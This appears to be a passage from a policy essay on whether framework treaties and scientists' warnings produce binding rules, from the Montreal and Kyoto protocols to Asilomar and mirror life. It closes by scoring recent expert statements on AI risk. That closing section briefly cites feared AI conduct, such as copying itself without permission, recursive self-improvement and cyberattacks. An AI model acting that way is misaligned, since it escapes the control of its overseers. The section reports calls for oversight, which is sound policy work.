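American self-interest best explains why the United States pushed for cuts before the science was settled, but not why Japan, the Soviet Union and many poor countries eventually accepted them. The trade ban and the fund better explain that. The Vienna Convention contributed less, supplying a forum and a date for negotiations, which the United States and its allies then used.

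### From "dangerous" interference to Kyoto

In the 1992 climate convention, governments set the objective of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but they did not define "dangerous". In Sunstein's terms, this is an incompletely specified agreement. Rich countries also accepted a loosely worded aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels.

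By 2008 only four states had not joined the convention. Barrett observed that compliance was perfect because no state had to cut anything.

European ministers tried to define "dangerous" in 1996 by proposing to limit warming to 2°C, but governments did not write that figure into a treaty until 2015. Even with a temperature limit, governments must decide how large a risk of exceeding it they will accept, because scientists can't say exactly how much carbon dioxide causes 2°C of warming. They must then divide the remaining emissions between countries, which Barrett calls a zero-sum game because a larger share for one country leaves less for the others.

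At their first meeting, in Berlin in 1995, the parties to the climate convention agreed that their existing commitments were inadequate and gave themselves until 1997 to negotiate limits for rich countries. This decision, the Berlin Mandate, resembled the Vienna resolution on CFCs, and governments again met their deadline, adopting the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997.

The Berlin Mandate also ruled out new commitments for developing countries. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any protocol that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. A mandate can therefore do harm if it settles the wrong question in advance. But developing countries might well have refused to negotiate without that assurance, since rich countries had caused most of the problem and made few cuts.

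Under Kyoto, rich countries had to reduce their emissions by an average of about 5 per cent between 2008 and 2012. The protocol could enter into force only once it covered 55 per cent of rich countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States never ratified it, so the protocol could not reach that threshold without Russia, which ratified in 2004.

Russia had little to lose under Kyoto. Its economy had shrunk after 1990, and by 2005 its emissions were 29 per cent below its limit. It could sell its unused allowance to countries that had exceeded their limits. Canada, by contrast, had promised to cut its emissions by 6 per cent, but in 2005 they were 25 per cent higher than in 1990.

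The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for exceeding an emissions limit was weak. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But governments had to negotiate the limits for that period, and each could refuse a limit it disliked. If Canada faced that 130-tonne penalty and would normally have accepted a limit of 500 tonnes, it could hold out for 630 and escape the penalty. In 2011 Canada announced that it was leaving the protocol.

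Barrett lists several ways in which the Montreal Protocol was better designed than Kyoto. Montreal's cuts are permanent, whereas Kyoto's lasted five years, though a power station may run for 50. Every member of Montreal must eventually make cuts, poor countries receive money for doing so, and the protocol has the trade ban. CFCs also warm the climate, and Barrett cites a study that found Montreal had already reduced greenhouse gases by four times as much as Kyoto was meant to.

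But negotiators could not simply have copied the trade ban into Kyoto. A customs officer can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but nearly every product takes energy to make, and two identical products may have caused very different emissions. The ozone negotiators had planned to ban goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, and dropped the idea when experts told them it was unworkable. A general ban on trade with countries that rejected Kyoto would have applied to the United States, which could have retaliated. The ozone treaty's better design therefore made a difference, but the nature of the ozone problem made that design possible.

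### Copenhagen, Paris and the consensus rule

The parties to the climate convention have never agreed on how to vote on important decisions, so they work by consensus. At Copenhagen in 2009, the leaders of about 25 countries drafted an accord that included the 2°C goal. A handful of governments, including Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela, objected, so the conference could only "take note" of the accord. Under the Montreal Protocol's voting rule, such a small group could not have blocked a deeper cut.

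A voting rule might not have made the climate talks succeed, because large emitters were unlikely to agree to let others outvote them. Ozone negotiators could accept such a rule partly because deeper cuts were becoming cheap.

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, but they let each country choose its own target. Each party must submit a target and replace it with a more ambitious one over time, but has no legal duty to reach it, as the Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* explains. The agreement was easy to join. More than 190 parties did so, and it entered into force in less than a year.

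### Reading firm duties into vague words

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, interpreted the climate treaties more strictly than many governments had. In an advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly, the judges unanimously found that a country's target under the Paris Agreement must reflect its highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing to the 1.5°C goal. Governments must then make a serious effort to meet the target, including by regulating private companies.

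The judges also found that customary law obliges every state to prevent significant harm to the climate, whether or not it has joined the treaties. A state that fails in these duties may have to stop what it is doing, and pay compensation if somebody can show that it caused the damage.

The opinion is the strongest sign that courts can later give vague wording a more precise meaning. It is not binding, but lawyers can cite it in cases where the ruling will be. The judges had binding texts to interpret, an advantage a framework convention has over an open letter. However, this reading came 33 years after the convention, and a court can't make a reluctant government comply.

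The United States is the most important example. In January 2026 President Trump ordered it to withdraw from the climate convention, a year after he began taking it out of the Paris Agreement for the second time. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect one year after the UN receives formal notice, and no other country has done it. The convention's light demands had helped keep the United States in for more than three decades, even while it rejected Kyoto, but they were not enough to keep it in under a president who opposed the whole project. If the judges are right, the United States will still have duties under customary law.

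### Acid rain and tobacco

Governments took smaller steps under the 1979 convention on air pollution that crosses borders. Their first protocol, in 1984, only shared out the cost of monitoring stations. The next one, in 1985, required members to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent by 1993, and most reported doing so.

Britain and Poland, two of Europe's larger polluters, stayed out, so the members may have been the countries that found a 30 per cent cut easiest. Downs and his co-authors warned about this kind of selection. A further protocol in 1994, which Britain joined, gave each country its own limit, based on how much acid its own and its neighbours' soils and lakes could absorb. The convention's research programme had made such limits easier to calculate.

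The World Health Organization's tobacco convention of 2003 requires much more of governments than the other three frameworks do, including health warnings on cigarette packets and, where a country's constitution allows, a ban on tobacco advertising. Governments adopted its first protocol, against smuggling, in 2012, and it entered into force in 2018.

The convention bound 181 countries in 2019, but it is harder to tell whether it has reduced smoking. Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues examined this in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (*BMJ*, 2019), using estimates of cigarette consumption from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries that together accounted for more than 95 per cent of the world total. Consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, so they tested whether it fell faster after 2003.

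They tested this in two ways. First, they checked whether the yearly change in consumption shifted after governments adopted the convention. Second, they used a statistical model built from each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development to predict consumption after 2003, and compared the prediction with actual consumption. Neither test showed that the worldwide decline had sped up. The first test gave much the same result when they counted from the start of negotiations in 1999, or from the year the convention became binding on each country.

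The worldwide figure combines very different results across countries. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the model predicted, while those in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that tobacco companies may have shifted their marketing to countries with weaker rules. Rising incomes also made cigarettes more affordable there, and countries joining the European Union had to adopt strict tobacco controls anyway.

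The study can't rule out a worthwhile effect. In 2008, for example, worldwide consumption had to differ from the prediction by 364 cigarettes per adult to show a change with 95 per cent confidence. A fall of 200 would have saved many lives but gone undetected. Actual consumption was 150 above the prediction. National policies such as advertising bans reduce smoking where governments enforce them, so the problem probably lies between ratifying the convention and applying it.

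### How long the first protocols took

| Problem | Framework adopted | First protocol adopted | Years between | Protocol in force | Further years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | March 1985 | September 1987 | 2.5 | January 1989 | 1.3 |
| Air pollution | November 1979 | September 1984 | 4.9 | January 1988 | 3.3 |
| Climate | May 1992 | December 1997 | 5.6 | February 2005 | 7.2 |
| Tobacco | May 2003 | November 2012 | 9.5 | September 2018 | 5.9 |

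The climate talks look less unusual than their reputation suggests. Kyoto came 5.6 years after the climate framework, and the first air pollution protocol to require cuts, on sulphur, took just as long. Climate negotiators lost more time after Kyoto, while they waited for enough countries to ratify it. The tobacco convention, the most substantive of the four frameworks, took the longest to produce a protocol. The delay mattered less there because governments had already put many of the important duties into the convention.

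These four cases can't show that frameworks cause cuts. All four led to at least one protocol, so we can't use them to estimate how often a framework produces none. They also differ in too many ways at once. The ozone problem had cheaper solutions, fewer producers, a trade ban and a powerful country in favour, and with only one example of that combination, nobody can work out how much each factor contributed. According to GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, most experts now regard ozone as a fortunate case that governments have rarely managed to repeat.

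Scholars of environmental treaties call a problem *benign* when countries want much the same thing and *malign* when their interests conflict (*The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* reviews this work). Governments probably write better treaties for benign problems, which are also easier to solve with a mediocre treaty. Comparing the treaties' results will therefore exaggerate the effect of good design.

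### Evidence from a larger number of treaties

Steven Hoffman, who led the tobacco study, also led a much broader review of treaties, published in *PNAS* in 2022. One team member told Nautilus in *Do international treaties work?* that they searched about 24,000 records. They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects but could combine the results of only 82.

The paper "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects" found that agreements on trade and finance were the exception. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. That average can include individual successes, and the Montreal Protocol is almost certainly one.

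Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to improve a treaty's results. Enforcement included measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's institutions. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This fits the contrast between Montreal's trade ban and Kyoto's penalty. It also weakens the hope that reporting and publicity will be enough to make minimal agreements work.

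Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because negotiators weaken the terms to satisfy everyone. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. The researchers think that negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour more than the legal duties do. If so, a non-binding declaration might achieve some of what a treaty does. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change course, in which case the effects would come from that decision rather than the signature.

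The finding on enforcement has a similar weakness. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. If so, adding penalties to a treaty they don't want to keep would achieve less than the review suggests, or would lead them not to sign.

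## What became of earlier warnings by scientists?

Unlike a framework convention, which binds the governments that join it, a warning published by scientists binds no one. The scientists have to persuade people who can make binding commitments, and their success has varied widely, as two warnings about nuclear weapons from the 1950s show.

### A manifesto and a petition against nuclear weapons

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Nine scientists signed it with Russell and Einstein. They urged governments to acknowledge that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle all their disputes peacefully. They would have welcomed a ban on hydrogen bombs as a first step, but thought both sides would start making the bombs again as soon as war broke out.

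The manifesto scores two of the five points used to judge how thick a text is, because it names the danger and addresses the governments of the world. Its phrase "peaceful means" is too vague to count as a remedy. Even with so little in the text, two of the eleven signatories needed footnotes to record their reservations. The geneticist Hermann Muller, for example, accepted a passage on reducing armaments only on the understanding that the reductions would be balanced.

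The signatories' one practical request was that scientists meet to assess the danger. The first meeting took place two years later in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* attributes the delay to organisational and political difficulties. For decades afterwards, the Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War.

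The chemist Linus Pauling, who had also signed the manifesto, wrote a narrower appeal of about 200 words after a speech in St Louis on 15 May 1957. Two thousand American scientists signed it within two weeks (Abrams, 2000, *Linus Pauling*). *An Appeal by Scientists to the Governments and People of the World* (1957), the version he then circulated abroad, urges an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs "now". It argues that fallout harms people everywhere and that an agreement is feasible while only three powers have the weapons. Pauling presented it to the United Nations in January 1958 with 9,235 signatures.

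Pauling's petition scores four points because it lacks only a body to check compliance. It is much shorter than the manifesto, which shows that a short text can still have substance. Kenneth Thimann, a Harvard biologist who signed the petition, thought testing was a good place to begin because anyone could easily observe a breach. This was true of explosions in the open air but not of those underground.

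In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Two months later Pauling learned that he had won the Nobel Peace Prize. The chairman of the Nobel committee asked whether anyone believed the treaty would exist without scientists who had warned of the danger year after year. He was defending a controversial choice, though, and had told Pauling privately that he had struggled to get the committee to agree to it.

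The timing is poor evidence for the petition's influence. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests eleven weeks after Pauling went to the UN, but it had been proposing a test ban since 1955. Abrams also points out that in late 1961 Pauling sent the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a draft treaty strikingly similar to the final one. But according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the United States had already suggested a ban limited to the same three environments as the final treaty in 1959.

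There is better evidence that public alarm in general mattered. In 1954 fallout from an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Two months later President Eisenhower told his advisers, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, later warned him that the political losses from further tests would outweigh "the slight military gains" (PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*). In these remarks, officials gave public opinion as a reason to stop testing. But Eisenhower's remark came three years before Pauling's appeal, so Pauling joined a movement that was already under way.

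### Fallout or the Cuban missile crisis?

The three governments negotiated for years without success, mostly because they could not agree on inspections. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Americans at first wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and later considered accepting five or six, while Khrushchev never offered more than three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

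In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war. An essay in The New York Review of Books credits the treaty to the shock of the crisis and Khrushchev's need to reduce the cost of the arms race, and argues that public opinion alone probably would not have produced it. History News Network gives more weight to the protesters. It reports that President Kennedy asked Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who co-chaired an anti-nuclear group, to assure Khrushchev that he wanted a treaty. Cousins then helped write the conciliatory speech of June 1963 that reopened the talks.

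The crisis probably explains the treaty's date better than its content. Fear of accidental war would lead most naturally to something like the "hotline", a teletype link between Washington and Moscow that the two governments also agreed to set up that June. Fallout better explains a ban on open-air tests. By then, scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in children's teeth. Kennedy also hoped a test ban would put pressure on China, which was close to building its own bomb.

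Once the negotiators excluded underground tests from the ban, they reached agreement in ten days, because they could detect the other tests without inspectors. The exclusion also meant that the treaty restricted governments less. Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, argue that by removing the most visible part of the arms race, the treaty reduced public pressure for a complete ban. Governments did not finish negotiating one until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. Pauling had asked for an end to all tests, so the governments adopted the part of his proposal that required them to give up the least.

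The manifesto may have contributed through the Pugwash conferences. Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025) describes how American and Soviet scientists at a 1962 meeting came up with "black boxes", sealed seismic instruments that could monitor tests without foreign inspectors. The 1963 treaty didn't use them, so Pugwash's influence is more likely to have come from the contacts it created between the two sides. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, introduced a study by the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, that found relatively strong evidence that the conferences helped bring about both the 1963 treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

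### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, to appoint a committee to write guidelines, and they proposed an international meeting.

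About 150 people, mostly scientists, held that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This helped people who disagreed on those questions work together, as a thin statement is meant to do. But the organisers were very specific about the subject that remained.

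*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level of risk to a level of containment. Riskier experiments needed sealed cabinets or laboratories kept at lower air pressure so that air would flow in, as well as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For the time being, scientists were not to do the most dangerous experiments, including any that used more than ten litres of culture to make a potentially harmful product.

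Although narrow, the Asilomar statement names a danger, a remedy and the people who must act, and it was to apply immediately. I score it four out of five rather than five because it left checking largely to the scientists themselves.

The NIH's committee first met the day after the Asilomar conference ended, and in June 1976 the agency issued guidelines that laboratories had to follow to keep their funding. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia article, describes the Asilomar rules as the model for these guidelines. The link between warning and result is clearer here than in the other cases because the same proposals went from the scientists' letter to a meeting and then to official rules within two years.

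The conditions for restraint were unusually favourable. The scientists who called for it would have to practise it themselves, most of them depended on one funder, and they had reason to fear that politicians would otherwise impose stricter rules. The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, but hardly any companies were doing this work yet. The NIH relaxed the rules from the late 1970s, as experience suggested that the experiments were safer than people had feared, but the ethical questions that the organisers had put aside remained.

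### Climate scientists at Villach and Toronto

In October 1985 scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, invited by two UN agencies and an international council of scientific unions. *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (Franz 1997) compared the meeting's findings with earlier ones and found little new science, although accounts of the meeting often describe it as the moment when scientists agreed that climate change was serious. The estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C dated from 1979. The participants emphasised that other gases were adding to the warming, so the equivalent of a doubling might come as early as 2030, but an American report had already discussed those gases in 1983.

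Their advice had changed much more. Thomas Malone, who had chaired the 1983 report and had urged "caution not panic", said at Villach that it was time to start work on a convention. Franz gives several reasons for the shift. The scientists attended as individuals, so they didn't have to defend their governments' policies. The group also included engineers and government scientists who were new to climate science and surprised by how soon the climate might change. Some participants had apparently heard from planners at home, working on dams, farm policy or coastal defences, who were becoming aware of the problem. Governments had also adopted the ozone convention seven months earlier, which made another treaty look possible.

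The Villach statement scores only two points, for stating the danger and for naming who should act. It called on its three sponsors to set up a task force and to consider a convention if necessary, but did not call for any particular cut in emissions. The sponsors created an advisory group the following year. The statement reached a wider audience through the UN's Brundtland Commission on environment and development, whose 1987 report paraphrased several paragraphs of it. Observers credit Gordon Goodman, who had been at Villach, with drafting that part of the report.

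The US Department of Energy complained that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. Other parts of the US government favoured a convention. They compromised by supporting a panel of scientists nominated by governments, which became the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Villach therefore helped create the IPCC partly because it led governments to take back control of the advice they received.

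In June 1988 more than 300 scientists, officials, campaigners and industry representatives met in Toronto. They called for carbon dioxide emissions to be cut by about 20 per cent from 1988 levels by 2005. A heat wave in the United States had made climate change front-page news, and so many reporters came that the organisers had to add press rooms.

The Toronto target had little scientific basis. Workshops held the year before had estimated that keeping warming to 0.1°C per decade could require cuts of up to 66 per cent. Some participants told Franz that campaigners had pushed the 20 per cent figure through. Others said that the working group on energy had calculated it, with half of the cut coming from greater efficiency and half from cleaner sources. The figure may also have been a compromise between the cuts the science implied and those governments would tolerate.

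The 1988 Toronto statement scores three because it named a danger, a remedy and a date. For years, campaigners judged governments against its target for cutting emissions, but governments left the target out of the 1992 climate convention. By 2005 the world's emissions were about a third higher than in 1988. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rose from about 351 parts per million in 1988 to 430 in 2025, according to All Our Yesterdays' *June 30, 1988*. The target made it easier to see that governments had failed, but the statement did not assign any of them a share of the cut.

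### Two warnings to humanity

In November 1992 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, published the *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*. About 1,700 scientists signed it, including most living Nobel laureates in the sciences. They wrote that humans and nature were on a collision course and discussed the atmosphere, water, oceans, soil, forests, species and population growth. They called for broad remedies such as moving away from fossil fuels, reducing poverty and giving women equal rights.

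The ecologist William Ripple and colleagues published a "second notice" in 2017, with 15,364 signatories from 184 countries. They checked what had happened to the problems in the first warning. Only the ozone layer had clearly improved, and governments had signed the Montreal Protocol to protect it five years before that warning appeared. Most of the other problems had got worse.

It is hard to trace any treaty or law to either warning. Both received a lot of press coverage, and the second led to an alliance of scientists and a series of further papers. Each scores about two points, for describing the dangers and outlining remedies. Both propose plenty of remedies, but a minister who agreed with all of them would not know which one she was responsible for. The first warning also came five months after the Rio Earth Summit, when governments had just finished negotiating their conventions on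 climate and biodiversity.

The second warning had nine times as many signatories as the first, but no obvious additional effect on policy. The Asilomar process began with a letter signed by eleven scientists. Signatures may help show that a concern is respectable, but by 1992 hardly anyone doubted that scientists were worried about the environment.

### Heritable gene editing

Asilomar left open the question of altering human genes, which became urgent after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for editing DNA. If a doctor edits an embryo, the resulting child can pass the changes to later generations. In March 2015 Edward Lanphier, who headed a gene therapy company, and several colleagues called for a voluntary moratorium on editing human reproductive cells. Medical Brief's *'Don’t edit the human germ line' call* reports that they feared a public backlash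 against other uses of the technology.

That December the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit in Washington. The organisers said it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients unless researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. They also wanted regulators to oversee any such use, but they did not call for a moratorium.

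The summit statement scores four points, as many as Asilomar, because it identified a danger and a remedy, had an obvious audience, and applied at once. But nobody had the job of deciding whether society had reached a consensus. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies went further, saying that clinical trials might be permissible for serious diseases if there was no reasonable alternative and researchers met other conditions.

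In November 2018, at the second summit, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). He presented his work as consistent with expert guidance, including the 2017 report. This was a poor defence because the editing met no serious medical need. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had safe ways to prevent him from infecting his children. The leaders of the US academies condemned the work but said scientists needed more specific standards.

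The guidance probably didn't cause the experiment, since the scientist was so ambitious that he might have gone ahead anyway. But it gave him a list of conditions he could claim to have met. A plain "not before 2025" would have been harder to reinterpret. Chile's minister similarly used the optional wording of the Paris Principles to defend a weaker human rights institution.

A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison in 2019, and China then made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo. This binding rule followed the scandal rather than the summit. In March 2019 specialists from seven countries had called in *Nature* for a global moratorium and an international framework to govern the technology, as Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) reports, but governments did not adopt one.

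In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They cited the lack of evidence on safety, the few cases where editing would be useful and the absence of an ethical consensus (ISCT, 2025). BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures. The organisations repeated the call in November 2025, after reports that companies were trying to make heritable editing seem normal (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

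Their text sets a definite period, which the 2015 conditions lacked, but it comes when some people already hope to sell the technology. Other critics object to the whole approach. The organisers of a 2025 summit on genome editing argued in *A Reset for Bioethics* (2025) that earlier discussions had put science and technology first and asked too narrow a range of questions. Asilomar worked quickly because it put science and technology first and kept its questions narrow.

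### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that bacteria built from the opposite forms might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies. Some of the scientists had worked towards creating such mirror life. The group recommended that nobody create it unless compelling evidence showed it to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts.

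Their warning also scores four points. In February 2025 nearly 100 people signed a similar text at a meeting to mark Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary. The text, as quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, says nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Like the gene-editing summit, the signatories did not say who would have to be convinced.

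Institutions have paid attention to mirror life unusually early. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The World Health Organization published *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* in February 2026, and the UN's scientific advisory board concluded the following month that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. Britain's main public research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse.

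So far, scientists' warnings remain mostly advice. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told The Biologist he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not immediately imposed a moratorium. United Nations University has called for a global forum to define red lines, which suggests that governments have yet to agree on any.

Mirror bacteria should be an easier problem than nuclear weapons. Nobody has made them, they are probably at least ten years away, and they seem to offer few benefits (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governments already had nuclear weapons when scientists began to warn about them, and saw military advantages in keeping them. Still, Rigouts and Becker (2026), in *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, describe possible uses in medicine and data storage. Mirror molecules that can't reproduce are much less dangerous than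 mirror bacteria and may make useful drugs, so researchers will have to agree on which work is acceptable.

### Remedy, audience and timing

| Text | Points out of 5 | Main result | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell-Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | 2 | Pugwash meetings from 1957 | Strong |
| Pauling's petition, 1958 | 4 | Partial test ban, 1963 | Weak for the petition, stronger for the wider movement |
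| Asilomar, 1975 | 4 | US guidelines, 1976 | Strong |
| Villach, 1985 | 2 | IPCC, 1988 | Fairly strong |
| Toronto, 1988 | 3 | A benchmark for campaigners | Strong, but governments missed the target |
| World Scientists' Warnings, 1992 and 2017 | 2 | Publicity and further papers | No treaty or law to link |
| Gene-editing summit, 2015 | 4 | No binding rule | A scientist claimed to have followed expert guidance |
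| Mirror life, 2024 | 4 | Advice and funding guidance | Fairly strong, but early |

Only two of the texts were followed by enforceable rules on the activity they warned about, and both named a definite remedy. The gene-editing summit also named one, but its conditions did not prevent the first breach. None of the texts settled who would check compliance, but at Asilomar a funder was ready to do it, and after the 1963 test ban each government could detect the others' open-air tests. This supports the earlier suspicion that the five points should not count equally.

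Villach shows that scientists can achieve something without proposing a remedy, provided they ask a particular institution to take a particular next step. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto similarly called for a conference. Both led to more discussion rather than binding duties, though that discussion may have made later treaties easier to negotiate.

The right audience for a warning depends on who can carry out the remedy. Berg's group needed to persuade other biologists and the NIH, so it hardly needed a mass movement. A test ban required action by governments that wanted to keep testing. For such cases, von Hippel argues in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025) that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists if the public is engaged. Fallout engaged the public because parents could imagine it harming their own children.

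Scientists' warnings seem to work best either before anyone depends on a technology or just after an event has frightened people. Berg's group acted before there was a biotechnology industry to oppose them, and the mirror-life scientists have a similar opportunity. Pauling and the Toronto delegates benefited from events they had not planned. Having a proposal ready can help at such a moment. The Americans first suggested a limited test ban in 1959, and it was agreed in 1963.

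### Warnings that people have forgotten

These cases are a poor sample because they are well known. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* argues that looking at just a few cases of unofficial diplomacy, such as Pugwash, is justified because the biggest successes account for almost all of the impact. Studying those successes may show how they came about, but not how often such efforts succeed.

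Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings and governments act after 10 of them. If historians remember 8 of the 10 successes and only 5 of the 90 failures, the success rate will look like 62 per cent (8 out of 13) instead of 10 per cent.

In hindsight, people may also overestimate the value of naming a remedy. Pauling asked for a test ban and governments later adopted one, so people easily connect the two. If a vague warning had influenced the same treaty, that influence would be much harder to see. Specific texts would then seem more effective than vague ones even if both worked equally often. The scores in the table have a related weakness, because anyone who assigns them already knows what happened.

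One way to reduce the problem is to study failures deliberately. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) does this for arms control. It includes Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that the superpowers let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, an idea the Soviet Union rejected within two weeks. Another way is to look for forgotten texts that closely resemble famous ones.

On 15 July 1955, six days after Russell presented his manifesto, 18 Nobel laureates meeting at Mainau in Germany issued their own warning about nuclear war. They too called on all nations to renounce force as a last resort. Max Born signed both texts, and within a year 52 laureates had signed the Mainau declaration. Few people now remember it. The two declarations were about equally minimal, but only Russell's group called for a conference that then met year after year.

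In 1961 the Paulings circulated *Appeal to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, which asked the nuclear powers not to transfer these weapons and other countries not to acquire them. Governments accepted both duties in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The match is at least as close as it was for the test ban, yet people rarely credit the appeal for the treaty. They are probably right, since Ireland had been promoting the same idea at the UN since 1958.

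## What has followed from experts' statements on AI risk?

Scientists and campaigners published at least seven prominent joint texts about AI between March 2023 and October 2026. None had led to a treaty by early December 2026. But most of the later texts contained stronger demands than the 2023 extinction statement, so we can compare the signatories to see who kept signing once a text included a remedy.

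### From a pause to an incident registry

The pause letter of March 2023 eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures, but Silicon Valley ignored it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). The extinction statement followed in May 2023.

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. A red line is a specific AI capability or use that governments would prohibit everywhere. The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026, but didn't say what to prohibit. The two nonprofits that manage the campaign, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, give examples, such as AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons or copying itself without permission. They endorse none of these and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

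A month later the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build such AI "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supported the project. The 2015 gene-editing summit had set a similar condition, and in both cases nobody was responsible for deciding when scientists had reached a consensus.

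*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, which is about keeping humans in charge of AI, is interesting mainly for its endorsers. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies. Few of these groups specialise in AI, and some of them rarely campaign on the same side. (The table below leaves the declaration out, because it is more a coalition's platform than a warning from experts.)

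In September 2026 a group of organisations asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or their successors, until it can be done safely. Their statement, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026*, criticises companies for the fact that they "set, measure, and judge their own limits". It calls for an independent authority that can enforce rules, outside auditors who choose their own tests and publish the results, and quick public reporting of serious incidents.

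On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter on AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026), they wanted developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first and to accept independent oversight. They also called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which it would eventually make public.

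| Text | Danger | Remedy | Who must act | By when | Who checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3½ |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Self-improvement statement, September 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
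| Containment letter, October 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

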